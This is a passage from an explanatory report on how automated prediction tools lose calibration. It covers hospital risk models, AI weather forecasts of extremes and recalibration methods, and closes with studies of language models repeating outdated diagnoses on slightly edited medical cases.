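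Very little of that gain came from watching the expert. When the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned in training when each expert would get worse. Feedback mattered more when they added an unexpected drop in the expert's accuracy, but it still contributed at most 0.58 points. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a system can plan for familiar fatigue than that it can detect a new kind of change.

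Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely defers to an expert can't detect when that expert's accuracy recovers. They suggest sending the expert a few cases just to gather feedback, which serves the same purpose as $\alpha$ but takes up the expert's time. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy has recovered from 70% to 90%. On average, it takes about 26 checked answers for the evidence to favour 90% over 70% by 20 to 1. If the system sends her two cases a day, that takes almost two weeks, plus however long it takes to learn the correct diagnoses.

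Weights learned on one subject may not suit another either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) trained combinations of human and AI forecasts on some topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. The relationship between the human and AI forecasts sometimes changed a lot from topic to topic, in ways that were hard to anticipate. A record of when to trust the human over the model can therefore go out of date even if neither has become worse.

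## How do automated decision tools lose calibration after they are put into use?

Most prediction tools keep the same formula after launch, while the patients they assess and the records they use change. In hospitals, these tools often still rank patients well by risk, but their predicted risks match actual outcomes less closely over time. AI weather models have had a similar problem with some kinds of extreme weather.

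### Nine years of kidney injury forecasts

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017) was an early demonstration of this loss of calibration. The researchers used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict whether a patient will develop kidney injury in hospital, then tested them on admissions from the next nine years. Discrimination remained stable in all seven, with an AUROC of about 0.75, but the models increasingly overpredicted risk.

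One cause was a falling base rate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, a forecast of 20% that was correct in 2003 should have dropped to 16.5%. But the patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. A model that treated these as risk factors would have raised its forecasts while the rate of kidney injury fell.

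EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, it predicted almost three deaths for each actual death, yet its AUROC showed no steady decline. Surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients because care had improved, but the model was not adjusted for that improvement.

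The other cause was a change in the link between the signs a model uses and the outcome it predicts. Suppose doctors once gave a drug only to severe cases, so a model learned that patients taking it had twice the usual odds of kidney injury. If doctors start giving the drug to milder cases too, the model still doubles the odds for all of them. Davis and colleagues found that the seven models' calibration diverged as such associations changed. Overprediction grew in the regression models but stayed small in the more flexible random forest and neural network. But a regression method that keeps its weights small drifted about as little as the random forest in Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which also covered deaths within 30 days of admission.

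*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive care units from 2010 to 2020, uses the term "level drift" for a change that moves only the calibration intercept, as a change in the base rate does. In structural drift, the correct weights for the predictors also change. In the Polish data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between earlier and later years, but these changes partly cancelled out, so the model's calibration slope stayed near 1 and only its intercept moved. A model may therefore not need new weights even when many associations have changed.

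### Four hospital tools after launch

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four tools that a large healthcare organisation was using on real patients over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained the tools or changed their thresholds. Each cell below gives the figure before launch, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| Tool and what it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
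|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: a diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

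Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before discrimination does. There is good evidence of this for tools A and B. In the first six months, the 95% confidence interval for A's calibration slope was 0.82 to 0.94, well below the 0.97 to 1.05 measured before launch, while the two intervals for its AUROC overlapped. For C and D, the early intervals overlap on both measures, so the order is unclear. D eventually lost the most discrimination of the four tools, but its slope fell the least, so someone who checked only the slope would have thought it the least degraded.

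A falling base rate can't explain these slopes, because it would have left them at 1. The outcome rates also hardly varied, with tool A's staying between 8.7% and 9.1%.

### What a slope of 0.71 means for a patient

If a tool has a calibration slope of 0.71 and no other error, the log-odds of the actual risk are 0.71 times the log-odds of the stated risk. The last column below also adds tool A's intercept of −0.36.

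| Stated risk | Actual risk, slope 0.71 only | Actual risk, slope 0.71 and intercept −0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 83% | 77% |

Going by the last column, a ward team that reviewed every patient with a stated risk of 10% or more would skip a patient whose stated risk was 8% but whose actual risk was 11%. Stated and actual risks agree at about 22%. Only about 9% of patients went to intensive care, so most patients presumably had stated risks below 22% and were in more danger than the tool indicated.

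But the last column is right only if Kopanitsa estimated the slope and intercept together. Many analysts instead hold the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, and −0.36 would then mean that A's forecasts were too high on average. Kopanitsa doesn't specify the method. So we know that A's forecasts had become too extreme, but not whether they were mostly too low or mostly too high.

### Missing and late data

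Kopanitsa also recorded other changes that occurred as the slopes fell. The table shows how closely each change was associated with a falling slope. More negative numbers mean a stronger association.

| What changed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
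| Outcome rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

In tools A and B, the inputs that went missing were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These gaps can make a tool miscalibrated even if the patients stay the same. Suppose that doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried, and that 20 of the 1,000 patients with no result deteriorate. The tool learns to give patients with no result a risk of 2%. Then the laboratory slows down, and 200 tested patients, 30 of whom will deteriorate, have no result yet when the tool runs. The group with no result now has 1,200 patients, of whom 50, or about 4%, will deteriorate, but the tool still gives each of them a risk of 2%.

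Late data can make forecasts too extreme. If a patient's latest available blood pressure reading is six hours old and alarming, the tool still forecasts a high risk, even though the patient may have recovered since.

Kopanitsa reports that missing and late data rose before or alongside the loss of calibration. Even a rise that happens at the same time can serve as an early warning, because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately but has to wait for outcomes. The typical outcome delay was one to three days for tool A, up to two weeks for B, up to a month for D and up to eight weeks for C. The delay hardly excuses missing the problem in A, because the tool made over a million predictions and anyone who compared them with outcomes each month could have seen the calibration slope falling.

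A useful alarm must also not go off when nothing is wrong, and Kopanitsa didn't test an alarm. The links in the table are only associations. Each tool provides at most about 24 monthly observations, and any two things that worsen over the same two years will appear related. The analysis adjusted for time, but it can't rule out that a third change, such as a new records system, affected both. All four tools also came from one organisation, and Kopanitsa kept them anonymous, so outsiders can't investigate what happened on the wards.

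### When a tool changes its own results

A tool can also look miscalibrated because people act on its predictions. Suppose tool A gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of needing intensive care, and early treatment prevents 10 of the 40 expected transfers. Only 30% are then transferred, so the tool appears to have overstated the risk, even though 40% was correct without the early treatment. This is the opposite of what happened with Hogarth's physician, whose typhoid predictions came true because he spread the disease. Van Calster and colleagues note that this effect makes a model particularly hard to judge once it is in use, because nobody observes what would have happened without it.

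This might explain part of Kopanitsa's results. Tools A and B, which prompted staff to act quickly, lost the most calibration. If staff give extra care mainly to patients with high scores, the high forecasts will be too high and the slope will fall. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but doesn't model it. The slopes of A and B had little connection with how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

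### Three tools through the pandemic

Some hospital models have held up better. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury from the older records of two German hospitals, then tested them on records up to 2021 (*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*). No model's AUROC changed significantly, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at one hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other, but it stayed stable for kidney injury, the condition that had caused problems in the veterans' hospitals.

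The researchers suspect the difference comes from how hospitals record outcomes. They defined kidney injury by diagnostic criteria based on laboratory values, but identified delirium and sepsis from the codes staff assign at discharge. If coding habits change, a forecast can stop matching the records even if the patients have not changed.

They also found no loss of clinical usefulness, but their measure, net benefit, gives fairly little weight to false alarms. It counts each correct alert as a gain and each false one as a loss, with the size of the loss set by the alert threshold. At the first hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, about 36 false alerts cancel out one correct alert. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of that hospital's patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%, so staff would have gone from about 7 alerts per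 case of sepsis to about 10. On the net benefit scale, the extra alerts are only as bad as missing one case in every 700 patients, but that assumes staff would take each alert as seriously at 10 alerts per case as at 7.

The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably came from patient records growing longer. They ran the models on old records, so the study can't show how staff would have reacted to the alerts. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite another hospital that shut off its sepsis tool during the pandemic after its alert rate more than doubled.

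### Weather missing from the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, so researchers can test them on events missing from their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, one such model, on weather from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample with a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 or above). They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms.

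A weather model trained without the strongest tropical storms predicted ordinary weather as well as a version trained on all the data, but it badly underestimated those storms. For one Category 5 hurricane, it predicted a Category 3 storm, "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". When a forecast started with a storm stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A third version, trained with the same number of samples removed at random, did not have this problem, so the missing storms were the cause.

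*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested leading AI models on heat, cold and wind records from 2018 and 2020. The AI models generally did better than a leading physics-based model on ordinary days but worse on records, and they fell further short when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem forecasting unprecedented weather.

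Later studies suggest that this conclusion was too strong. The AI models gave a single number for each forecast, and their training pushed them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature on each of 100 days is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best possible forecast of the average is 39°C every day, but it is 3 degrees too low on the 50 or so record-breaking days. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that even an ideal forecast of this kind falls further short as researchers select more extreme events.

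The scoring method can also change which model ranks best. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the physics-based model tended to do best when scoring covered only the extremes that occurred, while AI models generally did better when false alarms counted too. The differences came mainly from miscalibration rather than discrimination, much as in the hospitals.

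Newer AI weather models give probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two such models with a set of 50 physics-based simulations for 2022. Three days ahead, local heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as one of the AI models, WeatherNext 2, had forecast (close to perfect), and 1.48 times as often as the physics-based simulations had forecast.

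That study covers one year and one variable, and the results depend on which data the forecasts are compared with. When Wessel and colleagues used readings from weather stations, about half of the heat records were hotter than every simulation from the AI models, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based models. A single station can be hotter than the average for its area, which is what the models forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI models kept their advantage far beyond past heat and cold records, but that the advantage shrank for the most extreme winds.

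These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment, because a local record may still be within the range of the training data. London broke its heat record in July 2022, but the training data contained plenty of hotter days elsewhere. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model forecast storms in that basin much better than when they removed strong cyclones everywhere. Calibration for local records is therefore weak evidence about conditions that have not occurred anywhere in the data, and Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out failures in such conditions.

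### No pride, but no suspicion either

Unlike the baseball fans, an automated tool doesn't become more confident after criticism. But a tool with a fixed formula also doesn't adjust after errors, while even the finance chiefs widened their ranges a little after a miss. Someone has to notice the problem and recalibrate or retrain the tool.

People can sometimes notice a problem that nobody told them to look for. A nurse who sees that half the laboratory results are missing may decide to distrust a low risk score. People don't do this reliably, and many chess masters overlooked a better move even while searching for one, but a tool can't do it at all unless its designers build in a check. Comparing several tools may not help much either, since Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models tended to make errors on the same events.

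Counting missing inputs is one simple check. Another is to compare each new case with the range of the training data, but designers have to choose the right part of that data for the comparison. In the cyclone experiment, air pressure in the strongest storms was lower than any tropical pressure in the training data, so a check against tropical data would have flagged them. A check against worldwide data would have missed them, because storms outside the tropics often have pressure that low.

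## How can an automated tool be recalibrated, and what gets in the way?

A tool that still ranks cases well often needs only a small adjustment, such as a new alert threshold or a single correction to all its forecasts. A few hundred to a few thousand recent cases may be enough, but they have to come from the new conditions. Outcomes can also arrive late or be too rare to learn from, and a useful tool changes the outcomes needed to recalibrate it.

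### Moving the threshold

The smallest repair is to change the threshold at which people act on a tool's forecasts, without changing the forecasts themselves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this was needed, with a Google system that scores mammograms. The researchers ran it in the background at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, so its scores affected nobody's care. They had used images from about 2016 to set the threshold for recalling a woman for more tests. After two weeks, the system was flagging far more women for recall than the human who read each mammogram first, so they raised the threshold.

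| Share of women recalled | Service 1: AI | Service 1: human | Service 2: AI | Service 2: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the human's. The new threshold achieved this at service 1 but not at service 2. The system's discrimination had not declined, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images. New equipment was one likely cause of the extra recalls. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same maker.

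This repair needs very little data because the recall rate can be measured without knowing who has cancer. Service 1 screened 1,358 women before the change, enough to estimate the recall rate to within about 2 percentage points. Screening would have found cancer in only about ten of them, far too few to show whether the system was missing more cancers than before.

But a recall rate is a poor substitute for outcomes. Recalls should rise if more women have cancer, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the change than before it. Human readers had also become less inclined to recall women since 2016, so the standard of comparison had changed too.

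### Correcting all the forecasts together

A new threshold doesn't help anyone who reads the probabilities themselves. Analysts can correct the probabilities by adjusting the intercept, which means adding the same number to every log-odds forecast. They estimate this number from recent outcomes, whereas the base-rate correction calculates it from two known rates.

If the forecasts are too extreme or not extreme enough, analysts can also correct the slope by multiplying every log-odds forecast by a second number. Refitting goes further by re-estimating the weight of every input. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied all three repairs to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery, using data from Chinese patients.

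| | Original | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Weight for age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Weight for open-chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Weight for chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The intercept correction roughly halved every patient's odds. The slope correction multiplied all the weights by 1.34 because the original forecasts were not spread out enough. Refitting changed each weight separately and reversed the one for open-chest surgery, which raised the odds of complications by 64% in the original model but lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. Surgeons may have chosen patients differently in the new data, or the new weight may be mostly due to chance. Refitting hardly improved the ranking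 of patients by risk.

Retraining is the largest repair: developers train the model again on new data, and may give it new inputs or a new structure. It is the natural choice when the signs have changed, and Kelly and colleagues expect that big changes in how clinics take mammograms may require it. Retraining is also the easiest repair to get wrong when there are few cases. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, warn that retraining on recent cases discards what the old model had learned and may do no better than recalibration.

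### How many cases each repair needs

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) compared recalibration methods directly in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. Using a 2015 survey of American school students, they built a score that estimated the probability that a student had attempted suicide in the past year from 14 answers on subjects such as bullying and sleep. They then applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 and its calibration slope stayed close to 1, but it overestimated the risk in three of the four surveys. In 2017 the calibration intercept was −0.27, so an estimated risk of 10% should have been about 8%.

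The researchers then updated the score using 250 to 4,000 students from each new survey and tested it on other students, repeating this 50 times with different samples. They counted it as closely calibrated if the intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows the share of repetitions that met this standard with 1,000 new students.

| Survey | No repair | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Refitted |
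|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | failed | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | failed | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | met | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | failed | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The simplest repair, correcting the intercept, did best every time. With 250 students, refitting the score lowered its AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving it unchanged. A sample of that size typically contained 19 to 27 students who had attempted suicide, while refitting required estimating about 30 weights. With 2,000 students, the intercept correction met the standard in at least 92% of repetitions.

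The 2021 row shows that recalibrating a score that already works can make it worse. The score met the standard without correction, but correcting its intercept pushed it outside the standard in 16% of repetitions. Newer models weren't reliably better either. When Ma and colleagues built a new score from each survey and applied it to the next, only one of the three met the standard.

The intercept correction worked best in these surveys because the slope had barely changed and nothing else needed fixing. An intercept correction alone would have left Kopanitsa's tool A, whose slope fell to 0.71, badly calibrated. But there is other evidence for preferring small corrections in general. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

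### Deciding when to update

Many hospitals update their tools on a fixed schedule, which can leave a bad tool in use for months or make unnecessary changes to a good one. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector that starts an update only when calibration gets worse.

The detector keeps a running calibration curve and adjusts it slightly after each outcome, so that recent cases count for more. For each new case, it records the distance between the tool's forecast and the curve. It then splits its window of recent cases into older and newer parts at many different points, and compares the average distance in the two parts at each split. If the newer average is higher by more than chance would explain, the detector raises an alarm and drops the older part. It returns the remaining cases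 as the suggested data for the update.

For example, the window might hold 1,200 patients, with an average distance of 2 percentage points for the first 900 and 7 points for the last 300. The detector would drop the first 900 and suggest recalibrating on the last 300. As long as nothing changes, the window keeps growing, so the detector can pick up smaller and smaller changes. In simulations, the suggested windows contained mostly cases from after the change. The few older cases left in would make the correction slightly too small.

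Three hundred patients may be too few for a large repair. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test that compares the possible repairs on the available data and selects a simple one unless a more complex one does clearly better.

However, an alarm doesn't show what went wrong. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a tool that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny report that it typically flagged 19 patients for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136, after the medical centre started using the tool on a much broader group of patients. Among the kind of patients it had always covered, the number was still 22, so the tool itself needed little repair. With enough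 patients, a detector will also raise alarms about changes too small to affect anyone's treatment.

### Adjusting after every outcome

Some tools give a range instead of a probability. In conformal prediction, the width of the range comes from the tool's past errors. If 90 of a tool's last 100 temperature forecasts were off by less than 5 degrees, then its next forecast plus or minus 5 degrees should contain the true temperature about 90% of the time. According to the documentation for tsbootstrap, a software package for forecasting, this fails without warning when conditions change, because the old errors no longer give the right width.

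In 2021, the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a fix called adaptive conformal inference. The method aims for a fixed share of misses, $\alpha$, but sets each range using a working value, $\alpha_t$, which it changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider range. With a target of 10% misses and $\gamma = 0.05$, one miss moves $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next range is wide enough to cover about 95 of the last 100 errors instead of 90. Each hit adds 0.005, so it takes nine hits to undo one miss. This nine-to-one ratio makes the hit rate settle at 90%, whereas Dan, the forecaster who adjusted his range equally after hits and misses, ended up right half the time.

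The guarantee follows from the limits on $\alpha_t$. When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method gives a range that contains every possible value, so the next forecast can't miss. When $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, the range is empty, so the next forecast must miss. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so it always stays between −0.045 and 1.005. A tool that starts at 0.10 and makes 1,000 forecasts will therefore miss between 82 and 102 times, whatever happens in the world.

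The misses could all come just after a change, or all concern the sickest patients, as with the long-run guarantees for calibration. The ranges can also be useless. Three misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ to −0.035, and the next seven ranges then contain every possible value. If a change makes every new error larger than any in the past record, the method will still meet its long-run guarantee, but by producing about nine of these unlimited ranges for every miss. It needs newer errors to give useful ranges again, and tsbootstrap includes methods that give recent errors more weight or replace the old ones.

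As with the sharing rate for weighting experts, a large $\gamma$ helps after a real change but makes the ranges jump about when conditions are stable.

### A correction learned in clear weather

All these methods use outcomes from the new conditions. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show what can happen without such outcomes. They tested 16 models that classify images, for example by type of land use, on four sets of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur to the images at five levels of severity.

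The researchers mainly used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no forecast, this is the slope correction without the intercept. They chose the number using 400 clear images.

| Expected calibration error at the middle level of cloud | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on satellite or aerial images | 0.400 | 0.403 |
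| Models trained on everyday photographs | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The models were already well calibrated on clear images, with an error of about 0.04, so those images could not be used to estimate how large a correction the cloudy ones would need. Averaging several versions of a model helped only partly. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Setting aside the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence also helped little, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

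These results don't show that moving a threshold works better than temperature scaling, because the two methods were tested under different conditions. Kelly and colleagues recalibrated with two weeks of images from the new conditions, while Lehmann and colleagues deliberately used no cloudy images, because a user might have none when the weather changes. The mammogram system also still ranked cases well, whereas the satellite models' average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34% at the middle level of cloud. A perfect correction would have lowered the satellite models' confidence to match their accuracy, but they would still have been wrong about two times in three.

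### Waiting for outcomes

Users often have to wait for data from the new conditions before they can recalibrate a tool. If a tool becomes miscalibrated on 1 January, outcomes take eight weeks to arrive, and a repair needs four weeks of cases, the earliest possible repair is near the end of March. Every patient until then gets a faulty forecast. The wait is much longer in breast screening, where Kelly and colleagues followed women in their older data for 39 months to count the cancers that a reader missed.

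Kopanitsa suggests checking calibration with partial results or substitute events before final outcomes are known. These need care, because outcomes that arrive early can be unrepresentative. If a tool predicts readmission within 30 days, the hospital learns of a readmission on the day it happens but must wait 30 days to know that a patient stayed out. Anyone who counts only the settled cases from the past month will overestimate the risk.

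Hospitals can prepare for some changes. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that hospitals keep a team to watch for new software, coding standards and treatment guidelines. If staff know that a laboratory is about to rename its tests, they can update the tool's inputs beforehand, without waiting for patient outcomes. They get no such notice of a gradual change in who comes to the hospital.

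### Too few recent cases

The number of events matters more than the number of patients. As a rough guide for rare events, the typical random error in an estimated intercept is at least one divided by the square root of the number of events.

| Recent events | Typical error in the intercept | What a true 10% might become |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 8% or 12% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9% or 11% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 9.6% or 10.5% |

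A hospital with 50 events a year would need eight years to collect 400 events, and conditions might change again in that time. If it used only the last six months of data, it would have about 25 events, and the error in its correction could be nearly as large as the error Ma and colleagues were trying to fix in 2017. Updating anyway can do harm, and in simulations for *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method left the model worse calibrated than no updating when the event rate was constant.

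Small hospitals could pool their cases, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest, though a correction based on the pooled cases may be right on average but wrong for each hospital. The licence for a commercial tool can also forbid local recalibration, so some hospitals can only ask the owner for an update or switch the tool off.

### When the tool has changed the outcomes

Recalibrating on more data can lead to worse outcomes if the tool has influenced that data. In the previous section's example, early treatment cut the share of patients who needed intensive care from the 40% that the tool forecast to 30%. A hospital that recalibrates on these results will lower the forecast to 30%. If staff give early treatment only to patients with a forecast above 35%, these patients will no longer get it, and 40% will need intensive care again. The 30% forecast was correct only while the patients were getting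 early treatment.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with real intensive care records. They divided admissions to a Boston hospital into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and applied it to the next. For each death the model correctly predicted, they changed the record with 5% probability to show that the patient survived, as if the warning had saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

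After one round of retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity (the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged) fell from 44% to 27%. Among 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, which reports the version published in 2023, puts the loss at 9% to 39% of the original specificity.

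Saved lives may not explain all of this damage. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected patients the model rated as safe, and that this killed 1% of those who would otherwise have survived. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would normally die. The model flags 90 of them, so saving 5% of those removes four or five deaths from the records. It also correctly rates 396 survivors as safe, so neglect adds about four deaths among patients who looked healthy. To catch 90% of deaths, a retrained model has to flag more healthy-looking patients, most of whom will survive.

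The results fit this explanation. Average specificity over all rounds of retraining was 60% when the model had no effect on care, 48% when 5% of correct warnings saved a life, and 41% when half of them did. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when few warnings saved a life. The simulation is good evidence that a tool can spoil its own training data, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how much neglect the tool causes in practice.

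Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. One removed patients from the training data if staff had acted on a prediction about them, and the other identified those patients in the model's input. Both helped in some respects, but neither fully restored specificity. Both also require hospitals to record which predictions changed a patient's care. Kelly and colleagues avoided the problem by running their system in the background, but a hospital can't keep a tool in the background if it wants to act on the tool's warnings.

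## Do language models recognise when a familiar answer no longer fits?

Language models often repeat a familiar answer after a small change has made it wrong. Newer models that reason step by step before answering do much better on some tests. Training can match a model's stated confidence to its accuracy on one kind of question, but the match usually weakens on other kinds.

In 2023, Saeid Alavi Naeini and colleagues tested models on a round from the British quiz show Only Connect. Players sort 16 clues into four groups, and some clues seem to fit the wrong group. The researchers concluded that models were "fixated by red herrings". But a model may also fail such a puzzle because it doesn't know the right connection, so later researchers used pairs of nearly identical problems instead.

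### One changed line in a patient's history

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair is the first with a small edit that changes the correct diagnosis. The trap rate is how often a model that diagnosed the first patient correctly gives the second patient the same, now incorrect, diagnosis.

One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden, knife-like chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. He smokes and has a family history of collapsed lung. In the first version, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. The second version replaces that earlier collapse with a history of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism, a blocked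 artery in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and two systems in which several copies of a model work together. The last three columns of the table below cover only the pairs in which the model got the first case right.

| Model | First case right | Repeated the old diagnosis | Right on the second case | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
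|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B (a medical model) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's trap rate of 60.9% was the second highest. Chen and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its robustness, and they argue that stronger models hold stronger expectations, which are harder to overturn. The Qwen3 models partly support the claim about size, since the largest did no better than one with about a seventh as many parameters, though both had lower trap rates than the smallest. The claim about stronger models is doubtful because Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate of any single model mainly by making so many other mistakes, and GPT-5 got the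 second case right as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite having a higher trap rate.

The way the researchers chose cases could also inflate every trap rate. They picked cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival had almost equal probabilities in the source data. A model that simply preferred one of the two diseases, whatever the evidence, would get some first cases right by luck and then fall into the trap on the second.

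A language model wrote the edits, and three others voted on which pairs to keep. Four physicians then checked 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them, but no physician took the test, so there is no human trap rate for comparison. A doctor who saw the young man with chest pain might consider both diagnoses and order a scan, but only one answer counts as correct on the test.

At least two of the three judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had to accept the new diagnosis for every pair. But when these models had to name a diagnosis themselves, they got only 20–29% of the second cases right after getting the first right. In over a third of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the model never mentioned the changed fact in its reasoning. In the rest, it mentioned the fact but gave it too little weight or explained it away.

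### Newer models and decisive clues

All the models in that table are more than a year old, and newer versions have replaced most of them. Another medical test provides a clearer record of progress. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced this set of 100 multiple-choice questions, each of which pairs a familiar cue with a fact that makes the usual response wrong. In one question, a patient on blood thinners becomes less alert, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain.

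Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model available at the end of 2024 scored 52%, and some of the mistakes were strange. When asked about an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

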